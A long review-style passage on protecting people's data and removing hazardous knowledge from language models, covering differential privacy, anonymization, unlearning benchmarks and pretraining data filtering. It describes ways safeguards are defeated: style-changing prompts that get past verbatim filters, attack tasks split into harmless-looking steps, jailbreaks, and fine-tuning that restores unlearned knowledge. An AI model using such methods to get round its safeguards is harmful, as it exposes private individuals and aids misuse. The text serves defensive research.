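*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated passages from training data, became a standard protection after early extraction studies. In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that how often a model regenerates a sequence is strongly related to how often that sequence appears in the training data. Much of the early evidence came from duplicates already in the data, where repeated text may differ from rare text in other ways. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the number of copies. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B several times on the same 50 private details (email addresses and phone numbers), changing only how often each one appeared. When they entered the text that came before each detail, the model produced none of the details that had appeared once, 36% of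 those that had appeared five times and 90% of those that had appeared ten times.

Cutting ten copies to one can therefore remove most of the risk. Liu and colleagues warn that removing near-duplicates too aggressively could increase the risk, because passages with unusual wording were among the easiest to extract, and removing similar passages makes the remaining ones more unusual. Deduplication also misses a fact that several pages state in different words. It does nothing against inference, because Marta's posts are in the prompt.

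A *verbatim filter* compares a model's output with its training data and blocks long exact matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built one in 2023 that blocked every exact match, then got around it with prompts that slightly changed the style of the text. The output no longer matched the training data but still revealed what the model had memorized. Translation can also get memorized text past a filter. Mireshghallah and Li cite evidence that multilingual models carry sensitive content from one language into another, so a filter that looks for Marta's English sentences could miss them in French.

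Filters are no use against inference. The sentence "the writer probably lives in Melbourne" need not match anything in the training data.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what a training procedure can learn from any one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D and D′ two data sets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private at level ε if, for every such D, D′ and S,

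P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose D contains Marta's letter, D′ does not, and S is the set of models that would give out her phone number. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. So if training without the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, training with it has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million. A smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer together. In practice, developers also allow a tiny extra term, δ, on the right-hand side.

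The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, which *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes. In ordinary training, each example contributes an update to the weights, and an unusual example can contribute a large one. DP-SGD computes each example's update separately and shrinks any that is longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1 and the update from Marta's letter has length 4, DP-SGD scales it down to a quarter. It then adds the updates together and mixes in random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether her letter contributed.

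Because differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, it protects secrets better than familiar text. Suppose a model trained without one particular copy of a famous speech would complete a passage from it 40% of the time. With ε at 2, a bound that Liu and colleagues quote allows a model trained with that copy to do so up to 83% of the time. For a phone number that a model would otherwise guess once in a billion attempts, the same bound allows about seven correct guesses in a billion.

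A model can also satisfy the definition and still reveal something about you. Cynthia Dwork, who co-introduced differential privacy in 2006, gives the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. Differential privacy allows this because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Marta is in the same position when an attacker pastes her posts into a model. The model learned what tiredness and a change of diet can mean from many medical texts, and would have learned it even if she had never written anything.

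### What private training costs

Noor and colleagues tested differentially private fine-tuning on four models with one to two billion weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced 94.7% of the details that appeared 20 times in the data. With private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of the four models produced any detail in 9,600 attempts, even though some details appeared 50 times in the data. Ten random samples per detail also recovered none.

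The formal guarantee does not explain this result. It applies to a single copy of a record, and the limit on ε grows in proportion to the number of copies. For 50 copies, ε would be 250, which rules out almost nothing. The noise protected repeated details much better than guaranteed, at least against these attacks. Shrinking the pulls without adding noise was unreliable. It delayed leaks in some models, but in Gemma 3 1B it raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

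This protection made the models less accurate. In one test, the model has to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Llama's score fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma 2's from 86.5% to 73.8%.

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. To protect everything, a developer has to use the method from the start of pretraining, as Google did for VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025. It appears to be the newest general language model trained this way. One of its developers still used it as the main example in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026). The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers tried to extract about a million training passages and found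 no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had produced some. They also compared VaultGemma's abilities with those of two ordinary models:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| How an everyday scene continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |

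Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. The comparison is imperfect, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer design and training recipe. Still, the largest loss is in trivia, as we would expect from Feldman's argument about rare cases.

Even this guarantee weakens when a fact appears in more than one training sequence. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. It could therefore probably supply Marta's diagnosis if a newspaper, a fundraising page and a forum had all mentioned it. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies, the provable limit on the ratio rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million (e¹⁴).

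Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original training data and had it write articles on the same topics. In articles about AI, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The drop is modest, but the private models made up facts where they had failed to learn the real ones. If a hospital uses private training to protect Marta's diagnosis, the resulting model could give her a false one.

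*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that the method is excessive for chatbots because it defends against an attacker who holds the weights, while most users see only a model's outputs. That objection does not apply to models such as VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

### Changing the text itself

Anonymization removes or alters identifying details in a text, so it can work against both extraction and inference. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal details. If a hospital ran such a tool over its records before fine-tuning a model on them, the fine-tuned model could not memorize the phone numbers the tool had masked.

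Masking names and numbers does much less against inference. A tool that looks for addresses would not remove "hook turn". Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, therefore have a model infer what it can about the writer and use those inferences to guide the rewriting. "Waiting for a hook turn" might become "waiting to turn". They tested 13 models on real and synthetic online texts and found that this approach beat commercial anonymizers on both privacy and the usefulness of the remaining text. In a 50-person study, participants consistently preferred the language models' versions.

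Later tests show that a text stripped only of explicit identifiers can still reveal who someone is or expose sensitive traits. Lermen and colleagues built an agent that identified most of its Hacker News targets from profiles stripped in this way. They also cite Xin and colleagues, who found that commercial tools removed personal identifiers from medical records and chatbot conversations but left enough for an attacker with some background knowledge to infer sensitive traits. But Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models they tried struggled to identify people in anonymized court rulings, perhaps because courts remove more than names.

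These results cast more doubt on masking than on rewriting, because Lermen and colleagues deliberately kept universities, locations and hobbies, which a model that rewrites text might have blurred. But rewriting one comment at a time may not be enough against an agent that combines clues from ten years of posts. Rewriting also has to happen before others copy the text, and it can remove details that a post needs. Someone asking for advice about a job in a small town, for example, may need to mention both the job and the town.

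People can use the same approach on their own prompts. Mireshghallah and Li describe Rescriber, a browser extension that runs a small model on the user's computer and flags personal details before they reach a chatbot. If Marta then removes her name, the provider never receives it and cannot train a later model on it.

### Why refusal is hard

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This only partly prevents extraction, as Ahmed and colleagues' tests with books showed, because the memorized text stays in the weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that text.

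With inference, the model may never receive a request that looks harmful. It could refuse to answer "Who wrote these posts?", but the four-stage system that Lermen and colleagues built works without that question, and each of its steps looks ordinary. A moderator might want a summary of someone's posts, many search engines find similar texts, and a recruiter might ask which of several profiles best fits a description. The researchers are therefore pessimistic about blocking such attacks. In the earlier study that identified six of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, the attacker split the job into harmless-looking tasks to get past a model's safeguards.

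A model that refused all of these tasks would be useless for a lot of ordinary work. A provider could instead watch for suspicious patterns, such as an account that summarizes thousands of forum profiles. That might catch someone profiling a whole forum, but a stalker with one target wouldn't create such a pattern. Attackers can also divide the stages among several providers or run an open-weight model themselves.

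### Limits on bulk access

Platforms can make the text harder to collect. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outsiders can download user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. The search stage of their attack system cannot run without a large collection of profiles. These limits would do little against their web-searching agent, which investigates one person at a time.

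The same measures can reduce extraction by keeping text out of training data, although some AI companies crawl websites despite instructions not to. Model providers can also cap daily queries. This would slow an attacker who needs thousands of attempts to extract a passage, but it would not protect a passage that the model reproduces nearly every time.

### Whether privacy research is misdirected

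Most of these protections are stronger against extraction. One possible reason is that researchers have worked on it more, which is the complaint that Mireshghallah and Li made in October 2025. They divide privacy incidents into five types and give each type's share of the 1,322 papers they counted:

| Incident type | What could happen to Marta | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model recites her letter | 48.4% |
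| Direct chat leakage | A breach at the provider exposes her conversations | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An agent with access to her email sends it to a stranger | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference | A model deduces her diagnosis from her posts | 5.8% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | A search agent gathers scattered public details about her | 0.2% |

The first two types account for 92% of the papers.

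The count is weaker evidence of misdirected research than it looks. It covers papers on deep learning in general since 2016, and language models that could profile people from ordinary text are much more recent. A count limited to the last two years would be a better guide to current priorities, but the published results break down incident types by conference, not by year. The sorting rules also inflate the two largest groups. Papers on stealing a company's model count as training data leakage, even though the model is not training data. Papers on training without collecting everyone's data in one place count as protection against chat leakage, even if they have nothing to do with chatbots.

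GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and agreed with a human on 48 of 50. That is good overall, but a 4% error rate would misclassify about 53 of the 1,322 papers, more than the roughly 29 in the two smallest groups combined. The results also depend on which conferences were included. The last three types made up 4.4% of the papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences. The count left out conferences on how people use technology, where researchers might be more likely to study consent and everyday exposure.

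Most importantly, a count of papers can show that research is misdirected only alongside evidence of how often each type of incident happens and how much damage it does. Mireshghallah and Li offer examples instead. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. But this is direct chat leakage, which 43.6% of the papers already address.

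That example supports a different criticism that they also make. Much of the work in this group tries to keep data away from a central server, for instance by running a model on encrypted text, but most people use chatbots that store their conversations centrally, so they remain exposed despite this research. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) write in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that existing systems for encrypted use "remain far from practical deployment".

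The narrower claim, that researchers have neglected inference, is more convincing. A separate survey, *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that research has focused on training data and paid less attention to malicious use of models. More work on differential privacy or deduplication could not protect Marta from inference, because neither changes what her posts reveal.

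### The protections compared

The ratings below assume an attacker who can choose among several models and who, for inference, already has or can find the target's text.

| Protection | Against extraction | Against inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Strong for text repeated exactly, weak for facts stated in many ways | None |
| Verbatim filters | Block exact copies but miss translations and changes of style | None |
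| Differentially private training | Strong for details in one or a few records, with a large loss of accuracy | None |
| Masking names and numbers | Strong for whatever the tool masks before training | Weak, because other clues remain |
| Rewriting by a model | Strong for whatever it changes before training | Moderate, if it happens before publication |
| Refusal training | Partial, because the text stays in the weights | Weak, because each step can look ordinary |
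| Limits on bulk access | Partial, if they keep text out of training data | Slow down mass profiling but do little for a single target |

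## Removing hazardous knowledge by unlearning and by filtering training data

Hazardous knowledge, like that in the dangerous manual, is harder to delete than Marta's letter because it is spread over research papers, textbooks and forum posts. Many of these also contain information that doctors and vaccine researchers need. Developers therefore have to work from a sample of the subject and hope that the removal extends to the rest of that subject but not to neighbouring ones.

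Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge in two main ways. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the chosen material (the *forget set*). *Data filtering* removes the material from the training data. Unlearning takes far less compute, since filtering means training a model from scratch, but unlearning has proved much easier to reverse.

### The WMDP benchmark and its unlearning method

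Much of the research on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The experts who wrote them asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because questions about actual weapons would help attackers. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning, so the published questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

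The paper also introduced an unlearning method that works on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. The researchers first needed a direction in which to push these numbers. They gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice in a hazardous subject and another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Call the result v. They then trained the model to reduce a weighted sum of two quantities:

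forget loss = ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·v)‖²

retain loss = ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, h₀ gives the original model's activations at one layer, and h gives those of the model being changed. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and c sets the size of the push. The forget loss is small when activations on hazardous text move towards the novice direction, and the retain loss is small when activations on ordinary text change little. The researchers called this method CUT. Later studies mostly test a version called RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector.

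These are the results from 2024, for two open models that are now long out of date. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The general knowledge score is an average over many subjects, so it does not show how sharply Zephyr's scores fell in the subjects closest to the target, ordinary virology and computer security. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities.

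Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. A simple program that read the model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would defeat the safeguard had not found one after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 with the original model. They concluded that their method did more than mask the knowledge.

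### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge, or it may hold the knowledge in a form it can't currently use. A user who can only type questions may not be able to tell which, but further training can reveal the difference. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training on unrelated text may bring it back, which researchers call *relearning*. If the knowledge is absent, the model can only learn it from text that contains it.

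Three groups ran tests of this kind in 2024. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in models that had undergone RMU. Hu and colleagues made an unlearned model produce hazardous biological information again by training it on public medical articles, but the model might have learned some of that information from the articles, since they covered related material. Deeb and Roger ruled this out by using facts that did not follow from one another. They made a model unlearn all of the facts and then retrained it on some of them, and the model regained 88% of its original accuracy on the rest.

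The unlearning methods had therefore mostly hidden the knowledge. This is unsurprising for CUT, which changes only three neighbouring layers and trains the model to have different activations on hazardous text. Anything the other layers store about the subject remains.

Researchers have since designed methods to resist retraining, with limited success. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples, but outside testers have consistently undone such defences within a few hundred training steps (updates to the model's weights), and often within dozens.

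Hidden knowledge is a smaller problem if the attacker can't retrain the model. Li and colleagues had in mind models that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, can sometimes recover the knowledge even from these models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so hiding the knowledge achieves little.

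### *Deep Ignorance*

If a model never sees the hazardous text, there should be no hazardous knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch on filtered data. The study first appeared in August 2025 and came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

A filter for hundreds of millions of documents has to be cheap, so the researchers built one with two stages:

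1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small *classifier*, a model trained to sort texts into categories, reads the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous. This rescues documents that use the terms harmlessly, such as advice on covering a cough.

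The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The *strong filter* removed every document that the first stage had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the higher-quality data used at the end of training. The *weak filter* used the classifier on the higher-quality data and removed 4.96% of it.

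The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP. The filtered models did no better than guessing on a version of the test that compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, without listing the options. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by *circuit breaking*, a later-stage method that scrambles a model's activations when a hazardous subject comes up. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

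These scores may slightly overstate how well the filter works. Its list of terms came from the same collection of papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. If a hazardous topic was missing from those papers, documents about it could have passed the filter without affecting the score.

The retraining results are stronger evidence. When the researchers trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Accuracy rose but stayed well below that of the unfiltered model. None of the earlier safeguards they compared had withstood a tenth as much training.

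But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of 10,000 steps would cost only about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100. The $50 run did not fully restore the model's accuracy, so a full reversal may cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harder part would be obtaining good training text, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. The comparison is weak because Li and colleagues give that figure as the cost of the expert-written questions, while the retraining text consisted of published papers. Text on truly dangerous subjects could still be much harder to find than text on WMDP's safer substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question for future research.

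### When the document is in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who could read the summary. In an open-book test, with the summary in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

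Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the open-book test too, because circuit breaking also disrupts how a model processes hazardous text in the prompt. This suggests that each method can protect against attacks the other misses, at least when attackers can only write prompts. But every defence failed when the researchers combined retraining with the open-book test.

The study also found that, even in a closed-book setting, models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without any specialist knowledge. Filtering could also be unreliable against hazardous abilities that depend more on general skill than on particular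 facts.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes whole texts. If a long history of a town includes one paragraph on a dangerous subject, the developer must either remove the entire history or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead.

They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and a small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, called *loss masking*, the model could read these tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called *removal*, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

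For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The effect of token filtering also grew with model size. The largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing would.

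Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. The RMU model was initially much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, but it improved almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually. Among the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. A low score right after a safeguard is applied is therefore a poor predictor of how long the safeguard will last.

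After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This result counts against the worry that filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognize requests it should refuse. The researchers think the model learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering did badly, however, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

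Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the removed documents to train the model in the opposite direction. Every 50 steps, they adjusted the weights to make medical text less probable, and then continued ordinary training on the filtered data. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

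| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as many tokens as with document filtering alone, and the model's performance suffered much less in biology than in medicine. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Token filtering was about twice as durable as document filtering in this experiment, compared with roughly nine times in Rathi and Radford's largest models, so its advantage may depend heavily on the details of the setup.

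In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger figure, 305 million tokens, but they tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialized biology models, which developers typically release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the data. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on tasks involving viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap grew with model size. Retraining the filtered models on the missing data almost entirely restored their performance. In the most expensive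 case, a model with 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 1,500 times as many as the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained. Both their study and that of Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was more effective for larger models. But a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous passages that a filter misses, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

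### What companies disclose

Several leading developers filter their training data, but they publish few details. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card (safety documentation) quoted in Fortune (2025). It reused a filter it had built for GPT-4o. In a blog post on its study *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complained that no developer reporting this kind of filtering had described its method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that model cards often leave out even how much data the filter removed.

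This makes conflicting results hard to explain. The same survey cites OpenAI researchers who found that the filter used for gpt-oss was ineffective. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered too little or the model was capable enough to manage without the missing text.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The company had removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian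 article based on Reuters reporting. The model still did better than its predecessor.

That is a much smaller drop than in the biology experiments. Timing may be one reason. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not have removed anything the base model had already learned. The subject may also matter, because a model that reads and writes code well can find many flaws by working through a program, without having stored a description of them. Filtering out hacking guides would therefore leave much of that ability in place. Removing the programming skill too would make the model useless to most of its customers.

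### Whether filtering still matters

The main argument against filtering is that current models can look things up. The open-book test suggests that a filtered model with a search tool can find a paper, read it and explain it. Safeguards good enough to stop a model from misusing what it finds should also stop it from misusing what it has stored, so the filter would add little to them. Without such safeguards, the filter doesn't solve the problem. A model might also work out the missing facts from the science it retains.

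In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues answered the point about search by arguing that anyone able to give a model the right documents could read them without it. The model would therefore provide little *uplift*, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what they could achieve with existing tools. O'Brien no longer finds this convincing. He writes in an online post (O'Brien, 2026) that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has the documents may benefit greatly from a model that can work through them.

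He also worries that the study gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks an open-weight model would be safe only if it could neither learn the hazardous subject through retraining nor reason about it when given documents on it, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a model. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

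The other objection is that filtering could harm science. A broad filter removes knowledge that biologists and chemists use every day, but a narrow one leaves most of the surrounding knowledge, which the model can still use to help an attacker. The experiments with small models suggest that a careful filter can keep the damage modest, but they mostly used exam-style questions and don't show whether a filtered frontier model would still be useful in a research laboratory. A developer could avoid some of this damage by offering two models, one for the public and one with the hazardous knowledge for vetted users. Li and colleagues proposed this for unlearning, and Maiwald and colleagues describe newer training methods that confine the hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer can delete from the public version.

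Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because their developers have few alternatives. Anyone running such a model can switch off its monitoring and train away its refusals within minutes, whereas restoring the filtered knowledge takes suitable text and some skill. Filtering also helps when a model runs offline, or when the attacker doesn't know which documents to look for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field online. A model that knows nothing about a subject may likewise search for information on it badly, although the survey found no direct test of this in large models.

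Another argument for filtering training data applies to models that run on a company's servers. A model that has memorized a hazardous answer can give it immediately, but one that has to derive the answer from harmless facts may need to write out its steps, which the company can monitor. This benefit will shrink if models keep getting better at combining facts without written steps, as Greenblatt's tests suggest they are. It also disappears with open weights, because an attacker can run the model privately, where no one else sees its reasoning.

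## How removed facts can be worked out again

A developer can remove every statement of a fact and still leave the model able to work it out. For example, a model that no longer stores Marta's diagnosis could still infer it from her membership in a patients' association and the association's rule that only people with that diagnosis can join.

### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this problem an exact form. They write each fact as a relation between two things, such as (Camila, husband, Xavier), and add logical rules that derive new facts from old ones. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that follows from it under the rules. A method *deeply unlearns* a fact if the fact lies outside the deductive closure of what the model still knows. If K is everything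 the model knew, U is what the method removed, R is the set of rules and Ω stands for the closure, then the target fact k must satisfy

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means K without U.

In their example, a model knows three facts:

- Camila's child is Wyatt (the target).
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.

One rule connects the three facts: if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. If a method deletes only the target, the other two facts still imply it under this rule. The method has to delete the target and either one of the other two, so there are two *minimal sets*, each containing two facts.

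Wu and colleagues score a method on its recall, the share of a minimal set that it removes. If there are several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest recall. Deleting only the target removes one of the two facts in the minimal set, so recall is 50%. They also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside the minimal set that the model keeps. Deleting all three facts would raise recall to 100%, but accuracy would fall to zero because the third fact, which didn't need to be deleted, is the only one outside the minimal set.

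A method can have high recall and still fail. If it misses even one member of a minimal set, the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts, unless the method happened to delete another fact that the deduction needs.

### A test on invented families

To test real methods for removing facts, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people over four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about how relatives are connected. They had considered using real facts from Wikipedia, but found the collections too incomplete to show which facts followed from others. They fine-tuned four models on the invented facts, the largest with 8 billion weights, and then tried to remove 55 of the family relations, one at a time.

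They compared four methods. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training to make the target text less probable. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the text less probable, but limits how far the model can move from its original state. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the fact, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. *Who's Harry Potter* uses a similarly trained copy to find words that the original model should produce less often.

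Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself with little damage, but no method on any model reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The best result at 80% recall was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, with an accuracy of 77%, meaning that the model lost nearly a quarter of the facts it should have kept. When it had to keep at least 80% of those facts, the same method and model reached a recall of 75%. Accuracy fell much more on family relations than on birthplaces and jobs, as we would expect if unlearning spreads to similar facts.

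The task is hard partly because relatives are connected in so many ways that removing one relation could require removing more than ten others. The larger models did somewhat better. The researchers suggest that these models better capture how the facts are related, so weakening one fact also weakens the facts that support it.

The definition also leaves out conclusions that are merely likely. The rule about husbands and fathers does not always hold in real life, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. An attacker may be satisfied with a good guess, and a probable diagnosis could harm Marta almost as much as a certain one.

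### Cutting the paths to a fact

The invented families came with a complete list of facts and rules. A developer working on an ordinary model has no such list, and must first find out which facts and rules the model could use to infer the target fact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding them and test it on the Harry Potter books. In one of their examples, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings if it knows that Arthur is their father.

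1. *Search.* A program asks the model about Ron, notes every person and thing it mentions, and asks how each is connected to him. It repeats this from each new name until it reaches Ginny. The program also reads names from the model's middle layers, because the model may associate someone with Ron without mentioning them in its answer.
2. *Select.* Another language model judges whether the facts on each path really imply the target. The program then keeps only the facts that the original model knows, which it tests with multiple-choice questions.
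3. *Sever.* The program chooses the cheapest set of facts that includes at least one from every path. Mathematicians call this a *minimum cut*. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it, so the program prefers to remove facts that the model holds weakly.

Suppose there are two paths, one through Arthur and one through Molly, the children's mother. The model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each fact linking Ron to a parent and 0.7 to each fact linking Ginny to one. The program selects the pair of links with the lower total confidence for removal, which is Ginny's, at 1.4 compared with 1.8 for Ron's. The developer then uses an ordinary unlearning method on those two facts and the target.

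Wang and colleagues tried this with five unlearning methods on two recent open-weight models, choosing for each the 100 facts with the most supporting paths. These are the results for NPO:

| Model | Facts removed | Weakening of the paths (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| | Target only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 89.6% |
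| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 64.7% | 87.8% |
| | Target and cheapest cut | 0.926 | 77.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| | Target only | 0.568 | 89.7% | 74.6% |
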